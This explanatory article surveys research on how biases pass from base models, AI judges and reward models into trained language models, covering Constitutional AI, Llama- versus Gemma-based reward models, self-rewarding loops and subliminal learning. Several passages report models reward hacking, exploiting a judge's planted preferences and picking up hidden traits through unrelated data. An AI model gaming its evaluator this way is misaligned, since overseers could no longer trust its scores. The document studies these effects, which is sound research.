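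In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), model judges and educators agreed on which of two tutors was better overall. But the models favoured that tutor much more strongly, and their scores correlated only weakly with the educators'. With soft labels, that excess confidence would pass into the reward.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that a language model rated model-written feedback on student work higher than human raters did, and rated feedback from teaching assistants lower. In Constitutional AI, a model wrote both answers in each harmlessness pair, so a general preference for machine writing would largely cancel out. The preference could matter if a developer later tried to correct the reward with answers written by people, because a reward model that had learned it would initially underrate those answers.

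Human evaluators differ from one another, as *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) points out, whereas a single model applies the same preferences to every pair of responses. The choice of model matters too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a reward model corrected with human labels, found strong biases that differed from one labelling model to another.

Human labels are imperfect too, so when a model judge and a person disagree, the person's label isn't always the better guide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often answer labelling questions without having a stable preference, and that the problem extends to Constitutional AI.

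### Do written principles keep the prior in check?

Bai and colleagues argue that written principles make the aims of training easier to see and change. Anyone can read the 16 sentences that state the principles, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarize their combined effect. If the aims changed, relabelling all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons at Lambert's prices would cost less than $2,000 with a model and at least $180,000 with people.

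These are advantages over unexplained labels, but editing a principle helps only if someone has noticed the problem and the judge reads the new wording as intended. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how far judges agree on what such principles mean. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into rules and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied.

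For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This can happen even when agreement is fairly good. If each judge independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, the judges would split in half of the conversations. But for a few rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they split more than 85% of the time, compared with 94% if each judge had tossed a coin.

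The test may overstate the problem for Constitutional AI, where a judge compares two answers instead of ruling on one. A principle about humanity's benefit hardly applies to a request for a recipe, so a judge comparing two recipes could give each a probability of about 50%. Used as soft labels, those probabilities would teach the reward model very little.

He et al. found that telling the judges how to interpret a rule, such as narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement, though the effect varied by rule. Rewording ambiguous rules also made judgements more consistent. However, judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. *C3AI* (2025) instead compared principles with human choices, and found that the principles in Anthropic's constitution varied widely in how well they matched those choices. Principles about neutrality and caution matched least well. A developer could use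 a similar check to find which principles most need human labels.

Developers have since applied written principles to more than harmlessness. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards, in which a model grades answers against written criteria on tasks where no program can check the result. *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, reports that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human preferences. The balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public.

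The principles have also changed. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec sets out objectives, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts, and Anthropic's 2026 constitution contrasts predictable rules with judgement that can adapt to new situations. The paper describes an emphasis on judgement as more robust to change. Such an emphasis also leaves more of each decision to the model's prior, which readers of the constitution can't see.

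He and colleagues suggest that different base models could produce quite different assistants under the same principles, but they compared only the judgements and did not train reward models on them. A full test would keep the principles and response pairs fixed, change the judge, train a reward model on each set of labels, and measure how many human comparisons it takes for the rewards to converge.

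## Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

A reward model starts with the weights of an existing language model, whoever labels the comparisons it is trained on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much those weights matter by training reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same comparisons. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words such as "freedom", and the Gemma-based models to words such as "love". The difference shrank during training, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs.

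### Scoring every one-word answer

The method came from an earlier study by an overlapping team. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. A token is a word, a fragment of a word, a symbol or a piece of computer code. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, few enough to try them all. This exhaustive token search ranks every token from best answer to worst. The ranking is more useful than the raw scores because the models' scales differ, with one model's scores averaging −30 and another's 17.

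Two of the ten models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to several spellings of "love", while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and mostly broken code in the Llama-based model. The 2025 study attributes these differences to training aims, harmlessness for the Gemma-based model and helpfulness for the Llama-based one, but the base model is a likelier explanation because the 2026 paper reports that the developer used the same preference data for both. Preference data also affect the scores. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because those words often appear in rejected responses.

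The statistical evidence at that stage was suggestive. The base model alone explained about 27% of the variation in how closely two reward models' rankings agreed. When the 2025 analysis also included the models' positions on the RewardBench benchmark, those positions explained most of the variation, and the base model's contribution was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

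To measure the contrast between love and freedom, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary in their 2026 paper that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of human values. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships with other people ("family", "friendship"). The dictionary lists many entries as stems, such as "achiev*", which the researchers completed by hand because an automatic search would have turned "win*" into "winter". This gave 963 words, including 162 nouns.

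They scored the nouns with ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording, such as "of all time" in place of "ever". For each model and prompt, they calculated one median rank for the agency words and another for the communion words.

On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. A reward model that gave "freedom" a high score regardless of the prompt would not produce this reversal.

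The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If two groups follow bell curves that far apart, they overlap considerably, and a random member of the higher group beats a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference also appears among the highest-scoring answers, which affect a tuned assistant most. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

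The researchers also tried a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, only the ranking for care clearly reversed. The same models ranked the authority, loyalty and sanctity words higher under both kinds of prompt, so those results may reflect a general difference in how the models score the words rather than in what they treat as good.

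This survey cannot isolate the effect of the base model, because the ten reward models also differ in other ways. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. The ten models also came from several developers, who used different data and methods.

### The reward that separates two language models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already be present in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. Negative prompts again reversed the pattern. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained ones, which neither company had yet trained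 as assistants.

The difference between two language models can itself be written as a reward. For a starting model π₁ and a tuned model π₂, the solution of the KL-penalized objective described earlier is

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

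r(x, y) = β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect their order. This is the implicit reward behind DPO, but the algebra does not require that anyone actually made π₂ by tuning π₁. It works for any two models that give some probability to the same responses. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. (The paper defines β the other way up, as a multiplier on the reward, so the factor in its version should be 1/β rather than the β it gives. The order of the words is the same either way.)

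Used directly, the formula gives poor results because a ratio can be enormous when both probabilities are tiny. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 60% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.5. Now take a meaningless token to which Gemma gives a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion. The logarithm is 6.9, so the meaningless token ranks far above "Freedom", although neither model would ever say it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

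score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second. "Freedom" now scores 0.81 and the meaningless token about 0.000000003. The weighted score is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. It ranks words by how much they contribute to a difference that a user could notice.

To test the weighting, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". They checked which of eight candidate formulas recovered the ten words from the model's probabilities. The formula above tied for the best result. The researchers preferred it to its closest rival because swapping the two models simply reverses the ranking it produces.

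The score ranked "Freedom" first of the 85,517 tokens shared by the original pair, as the word that most distinguished Llama from Gemma. "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with size. However, two of the tokens that Llama favoured most would count towards communion. "Friend" was sixth, and the fragment "Har", which may be the start of "Harmony", was seventh.

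### Identical training from two starting points

Differences in size, developer and data complicate the survey. The controlled experiment removes them, except for a small difference in size. Christian and colleagues built reward models on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the Bradley-Terry loss and the same settings for both. They trained each model for two passes over its data with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts small matrices added to the network rather than every weight.

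They used two datasets with no pairs in common. One was the second version of Skywork's preference data, with about 77,000 pairs. The other was Unified Feedback, with about 850,000 pairs, from which they drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary again to follow the agency and communion words through training.

On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing. The two models' scores moved towards each other between the first and last saved versions. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

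A third of this run is about 3,200 steps. At 16 training pairs per step, each model had seen some 51,000 pairs by then. The gap changed little further over the rest of the run, which covered the last third of the first pass through the data and all of the second. The overall rankings had also largely settled by step 4,000, when both models put roughly nine in ten pairs of tokens in their final order.

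The sets of different sizes show that more preference data reduced the gap, while the choice between Skywork and Unified Feedback made little difference.

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed, then levelled off |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Mitigated |
| Qwen with Llama or Gemma | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Still open |
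| Llama and Gemma, regularized | More than 630,000 | Large |

The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes approximately 100,000 pairs or more. This figure is rough because each point in the comparison is a single trained model, so chance differences between runs could shift it. The larger sets also meant longer training, since two passes over 106,000 pairs take about eight times as many steps as two passes over 13,000. The plateau on Skywork suggests that extra steps alone would not have been enough, but the experiment did not vary steps and data separately.

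The estimate did not hold for a third base model. In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the same way, and its reward model leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's. On the Skywork data the leaning did not weaken and may have grown, and after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback the gap remained.

This result suggests that the weights supply more than a starting score that the labels gradually overwrite, since identical labels should otherwise have drawn all three models together. The weights also determine which responses a network represents as similar, and so how a label on one response changes the score of another. For example, a preference for a clear answer to a coding question might raise the score of "choice" in one model and of "help" in another. A base model's prior is therefore not equivalent to a fixed number of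 comparisons that a developer could outnumber, unlike the thousand synthetic comparisons in the earlier worked count.

### A training method that preserves the base model

The largest amount of data in the table belongs to reward models from another team. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, wanted reward models to judge unfamiliar material more accurately. The new output layer that produces the score starts with random weights, and training it can distort what the network learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues kept the old layer, which predicts text, alongside the new one and trained both:

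total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term, weighted by α, keeps the network able to write text. The simplest version, which they found the most stable, trains the network to predict the preferred responses. With 400,000 training pairs and a small Gemma model, this version raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs from the training collection, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

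Christian and colleagues found a large gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions of these models, even though the team that built them had trained both on a mixture of 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork's data. They suggest that the regularization may preserve the base model's leanings along with its ability to write. If so, developers face a tradeoff, because the inherited features that help a reward model judge unfamiliar text would also carry the bias. But no experiment has yet compared this gap in models trained on the same data with and without the regularization. The models that first ranked "love" and "freedom" at the top in 2025 also came from the team that built these models, so that early contrast may have been larger than ordinary training would produce.

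### Did the preference data contradict the bias?

A gap that remains after training on 77,000 comparisons is evidence of lock-in only if those comparisons contradict the bias. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the Skywork data. The first version had about 82,000 pairs. Llama models wrote the prompts and both responses for 73% of them, and ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, chose the better response. People labelled only 17% of the pairs. At least 46% of the dataset is maths and coding. The second version dropped about 5,000 of the Llama-written pairs because their prompts overlapped with a benchmark, but the proportions remained similar.

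Few comparisons of this kind bear on whether freedom matters more than love, so the remaining gap could persist for lack of evidence, as in the earlier example of comparisons between equally blunt answers. Both models changed their scores for these words, so the comparisons did provide some information, but it was probably indirect. A direct test would have people compare answers that differ mainly in agency and communion, then train both reward models on those labels. If the gap remained after thousands of such comparisons, the case for lock-in would be much stronger.

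Both reward models learned from the same pairs, so the experiment isolates the effect of the starting weights and does not test whether data written by Llama pass on Llama's leanings. The Llama-based model moved towards communion while training mostly on text by other Llama models. This is only weak evidence that those models' leanings had little effect, because the same model wrote both responses in each of those pairs, and a leaning that the responses shared would have largely cancelled out. To test the effect of authorship, a researcher could have Llama and Gemma each write a dataset, then train reward models from both starting points on each one.

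A smaller gap between two reward models does not mean that either is closer to what people want, because reward models can converge on an answer that differs from the human one. The 2025 study compared its ten models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. For a random pair of items, a reward model agreed with the human ranking about 64% of the time, while two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time. Visitors put "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. However, the visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for context.

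### From single words to full answers

These reward models trained on responses much longer than the one-word answers scored in an exhaustive token search. In the first version of the Skywork data, the average response is 527 tokens long. The training comparisons therefore do little to determine the reward for one-word answers, and the weights inherited from the base model should matter most there. This makes exhaustive token search a sensitive way to detect a base model's influence, but it probably overstates that influence on ordinary answers.

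The 2026 paper cites the 2025 study's results on longer responses as preliminary evidence that the findings generalize. The 2025 study searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time, and found similar words, such as "LIFE" and "LOVE". But the searches for two-token and three-token answers used a single Gemma-based model, so they don't show that Llama and Gemma differ in longer responses.

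Other work has found signs of inheritance in scores for complete responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites a RewardBench 2 finding that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. In the paper's own tests of five reward models, scores depended on how closely a response resembled a particular language model's style. Removing one direction from a model's internal representation reduced several simpler biases but did not work well for the style bias.

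Developers have deliberately targeted some biases, such as the preference for longer answers. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to maths problems. Several newer models, trained on data curated to prevent this, penalized wordy answers, and some even preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. These models differ in many ways besides their data, but the result suggests that targeted examples can remove a bias and even create the opposite one. By contrast, nobody had curated the Skywork or Unified Feedback data to balance agency against communion.

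The controlled experiment has other limits. It used models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and tracked only two value dimensions on one positive prompt. Christian and colleagues point out that correcting many inherited preferences at once might take more data. The comparisons across model sizes make it less likely that the difference is limited to small models, but they cover only word probabilities in language models, and nobody repeated the reward training at larger scales.

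The researchers did not use their reward models to tune an assistant, but they expect the bias to carry over to one, since tuning favours the highest-scoring answers. If a developer builds both the assistant and the reward model on Llama, the bias could enter twice. The KL penalty would keep the assistant close to Llama's original probabilities, and the reward would push it further towards the same bias.

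### Value trade-offs during preference training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar result when they studied assistants during preference training in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They gave language models short scenarios from a psychological study of politeness. In one, a person has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's rating out of five stars, and the model chooses among eight replies, which are four descriptive words and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind about a bad cake tend to say something like "not amazing".

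From many such choices, Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights in a formula for how speakers decide what to say:

total utility = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation

Information measures how well the listener can infer the true opinion, and kindness measures how good the reply will make the listener feel. Self-presentation measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. A separate parameter, φ, describes that balance and ranges from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure honesty).

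The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two datasets, using both DPO and PPO, for a total of eight runs. One dataset was UltraFeedback, which has machine-written feedback, and the other was Anthropic's set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each run began with SFT on the preferred responses. During the preference training that followed, the researchers measured the weights at regular intervals.

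The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information than the Anthropic data, which generally led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than Llama throughout training, whichever dataset or algorithm the researchers used.

One measure, φ, did converge under PPO, ending near 0.7 in all four runs. Under DPO, it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may explain the convergence. Murthy and colleagues also note that each run made only one pass over the preference data, so it is unclear whether longer training would have closed the other gaps.

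Unlike the experiments of Christian and colleagues, these results cannot show that the learned reward was biased, because they describe assistants, which can keep old habits even under an accurate reward. The two studies also differ on Qwen. The Qwen reward model favoured words about relationships more than the Llama one did, but the Qwen assistant put more weight on information and generally less on kindness. The models differ in size and the tasks have little in common, so a developer could not safely use a ranking of single words to predict how an assistant would talk about a bad cake.

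## Self-rewarding models and what a judge's scores pass on

Constitutional AI used a model's labels in a single round. In preference bootstrapping, a model's judgements supply the preference data for the next model, which may then become the judge. Any bias in the first judge can therefore carry into the training data for later models. Researchers published two forms of the idea in January 2024. One uses a reward model to make training pairs for its successor. In the other, a single language model writes answers, judges them and is trained on the results.

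### The best and worst of 64 answers

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tried to improve reward models without paying for more human labels. They trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, an SFT model generated 64 new answers, and the preference model compared them in a tournament to find the best and the worst, which became a new training pair. They then trained a second reward model on an equal mixture of human and synthetic pairs.

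Choosing the best and worst of 64 answers makes labelling errors less likely, since they usually differ more than two random answers. The paper guarantees that if the preference model's probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, the label is correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε as the number of answers grows. For an ε of 0.1, that is at least 80%.

The guarantee offers little protection against a systematic bias, because ε is the largest error on any pair. Suppose the preference model gives tactful answers a 90% chance of winning when people prefer them 30% of the time. Then ε is at least 0.6, and the guarantee is uninformative. Choosing the highest- and lowest-ranked answers could even concentrate the bias. Among 64 equally accurate answers, this preference model would tend to rank the most tactful first and the bluntest last, so the chosen pair would show the bias especially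 clearly.

Pace and colleagues report that the method raised average agreement with held-out human comparisons by up to about 2.3%, whereas doubling the human data typically adds about 1%. The gains were larger when the first preference model was better. Because these experiments started with human labels, they show that a model can extend a reward learned from people, but they don't test whether people could correct a reward that began with a model.

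### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example included a short justification and a score out of five, both written by a model. The researchers kept the examples whose scores ranked the answers as human raters had, so human judgement shaped the first judge.

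In each round of self-rewarding training, a separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt and scores every answer three times for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair, unless the scores are tied. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs, and the improved model wrote and judged 6,942 more for the second.

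With GPT-4 as an outside judge, the model after one round beat its predecessor on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. After the next round, it beat the first-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds. The model's own judgments also agreed slightly more with human rankings, up from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it received no further human examples of judging.

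Average agreement can rise while a particular bias grows, and a bias toward longer answers is the obvious candidate here. The final model's answers were 2.3 times as long as those of the model that started the self-rewarding rounds, growing by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. Longer answers can be better, and the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts broadly agreed with GPT-4's judgments. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length is correlated with judged quality, and they did not separate the two. A separate reward model would not necessarily avoid the problem, since Fein and colleagues found length biases in such models too.

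### A small bias over three rounds

Whether a judge's bias grows depends on which model each round starts from and whether the judge changes. Suppose a model gives tactful answers 60% of the time and blunt ones 40%. People like both equally, but the judge picks the tactful answer in 60% of pairs with one of each. With β = 1, one round of tuning multiplies the odds of a tactful answer by 60/40, or 1.5. The odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, so the model now gives tactful answers 69% of the time.

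The table shows the share of tactful answers over three rounds. The changing judge prefers tact exactly as often as the latest model answers tactfully.

| Judge | Each round starts from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original model | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Fixed | Previous model | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Changes with the model | Original model | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Changes with the model | Previous model | 69% | 84% | 96% |

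If every round uses the same judge and starts from the same initial model, it repeats the same calculation and the bias stays level. If each round starts from the previous model instead, the bias grows without any new evidence that people like tact. With a fixed judge, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. If the judge changes too, each round squares the odds, taking them from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6.

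As the share grows, people also have fewer mixed pairs to judge, as in the earlier example of the tuned assistant. At a 60% share, 48% of random pairs are mixed, but at 96% only about 7% are.

The last row is a simple case of the process that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically. In the paper, the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of its own probability of giving that answer. The paper proves that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. This influence is the effect of the starting model's uncertainty, measured by how little probability it gives its most probable answer. Which answer is most probable can stay the same, so an early bias can survive. If the model in the example had begun with 40% tactful answers, the same rule would have reduced that share to 31%, 16% and then 4%.

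*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which discusses self-training in general, cites a proof that a model which learns like a Bayesian from its own output steadily amplifies its prior biases. But in the paper's own fine-tuning experiments, some properties of the language did not change steadily in one direction.

### When traits grow in practice

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained them with DPO over several cycles to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's. When each cycle continued from the previous weights, the traits often grew, sometimes to an extreme. They grew in only one configuration when each cycle restarted from the original model, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

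Imitation alone rarely had this effect. When Roe and colleagues fine-tuned each new model on its predecessor's answers, most traits held steady or faded. In one exception, a model seeded with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more and more optimistic until its answers were mostly repeated emojis. With 26 examples, the trait almost vanished. The DPO experiments always treated the newer answer as better, so they test the effect of a loop but not how a realistic judge would behave in one.

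In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) studied self-rewarding with models much smaller than Llama 2 70B. These models graded answers poorly when prompted, so the researchers scored each answer with DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of reasoning and knowledge questions.

| Training | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
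|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 48.0% | 40.1% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| CREAM | 48.8% | 50.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| External reward | 58.9% | 59.4% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

Before these rounds, Llama 2 scored 49.4% and Llama 3 scored 80.2%. The external reward came from a separate reward model, with help from the correct answers.

CREAM has the current model and its predecessor rank the same five answers. The more their rankings agree, the more strongly training pushes the next model to prefer the best answer over the worst. If the two models order 73% of pairs the same way, the pair of best and worst answers gets a soft label of 73%, much like those in Constitutional AI. If they order only half the pairs the same way, the label expresses no preference.

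Wang and colleagues attribute the decline under plain self-rewarding to accumulated bias, but their measurements suggest that noise also caused much of it. In the first comparison for Llama 3, consecutive judges ranked only 39% of pairs in the same order, which is worse than chance. A judge with a stable bias would repeat its rankings. CREAM can therefore reduce the damage from erratic labels, but it would give nearly full weight to a mistake the model makes every round.

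Later work has kept the emphasis on consistency or made the judging more detailed. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that its different ways of scoring an answer agree. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution, an area where earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly. It also describes a method in which the model evaluates its own judgements. Any of these checks could miss a bias that all of a model's judgements share.

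Correct answers from outside the loop provide a different kind of check. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve problems using rewards from a model that evaluated its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write answers that the evaluator would approve. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. This is encouraging for using small amounts of real data to correct a bias, but here the correct answers were part of training rather than added after a bias had formed, and questions about tact have no correct answers to supply.

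New comparisons can sometimes slow the growth of a bias even when the labels still favour it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes retraining the reward model over five rounds, each time adding preference data from the newly tuned model. The share of biased answers rose rapidly towards 100% in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then almost every new answer was biased, so the bias rarely appeared only in the preferred answer of a pair, and the average evidence that biased answers were preferred weakened. Answer quality also improved less.

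### Judges that favour their own students

A bias can also go unnoticed because the judge used for evaluation shares it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an inflated score that a judge gives a student model because the judge is related to the student's teacher. The judge may be the teacher itself, a model descended from it or another model in its family.

To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small base model, on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, if each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student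 40%, the score is 20%.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but not universal. A larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern. With different GPT and Gemini versions as judges, the score fell to 8.9% for closely related versions and 2.8% for older ones.

The score also fell when the teachers supplied only labels. Li and colleagues first trained the student on human-written answers, then had each teacher compare pairs of the student's own responses for DPO. Leakage was 5.2%, less than a quarter of the leakage for students that imitated their teachers' answers. Teachers' written answers are a separate route by which traits reach the student. Mixing human-written answers into the imitation data reduced leakage roughly in proportion to their share, and there was no threshold share of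 teacher-written answers below which leakage disappeared. This resembles the dilution in the earlier worked count.

The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, although a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that the judges were responding partly to familiar style. If a developer uses the same model to label the training data and evaluate the result, a higher score may reflect that model's influence on the training data rather than an improvement.

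### Preferences hidden in numbers

Some judge biases are easy to see. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave a judge preferences for certain words, formats, tones or self-praise, and tested each on two datasets. The trained model exploited the preference in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the favoured behaviour may have been too rare for the model to discover, just as a rare habit could stay rare in the earlier bluntness example.

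Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes came to favor cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), whose title attributes the effect to a fine-tuning method, reports that a student might respond to a question about animals with "Purrfect!"

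In that experiment the student copied text that the teacher had written. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instead had a neutral student write five number sequences for each prompt and a judge score them. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers measured how much an instruction to love an animal raised the probability the judge assigned to each sequence. They treated the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

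Training on these pairs moved the student towards the judge's preferred animal, and reversing the labels moved it away. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. Magistrali and colleagues isolated the animal preference by subtracting the neutral judge's scores, but an ordinary judge's scores also reflect everything else the judge responds to, which could obscure such a weak signal.

### What a judge's scores pass on

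*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that advantage by training students on a judge's full score. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The student makes eight attempts at each prompt, and the judge scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the spread, and raises the probability of attempts that scored above average. The student trains only on its own output and never receives any text from the judge.

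The students were Llama and Qwen models with between one and two billion parameters. They wrote lists of invented words or numbers, under rules that excluded the animal names. The judge was the student's own starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to favour a particular animal. Its score for a list was the log probability it assigned to that list, rather than a written grade as in self-rewarding training.

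GRPO changes a student's preferences for many reasons unrelated to the animal its judge loves. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts but different judges. In one pair, one judge loved sloths and the other loved lemurs. After 80 training steps, they compared how far each student's preference between the two animals had moved.

The experiment had 48 designs, one for each combination of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two designs were excluded because too few of the student's lists followed the format. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved towards its judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about 5% of the positive results should be false alarms. Some of the 17 used lists of numbers, which could not contain any letters of an animal's name.

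To confirm the cause, the researchers split the reward into the part that both judges shared and the part on which they differed. In the two designs they tested, removing the second part stopped the transfer, although the students changed as much overall as before. The part that carried the trait made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

The shifts were very small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animal names by a factor of 1.07. If one student gave each name a 50% chance, its partner would give the favoured animal about 51.7%. With the largest of the 17 shifts, a factor of about 1.18, the partner would give it 54%.

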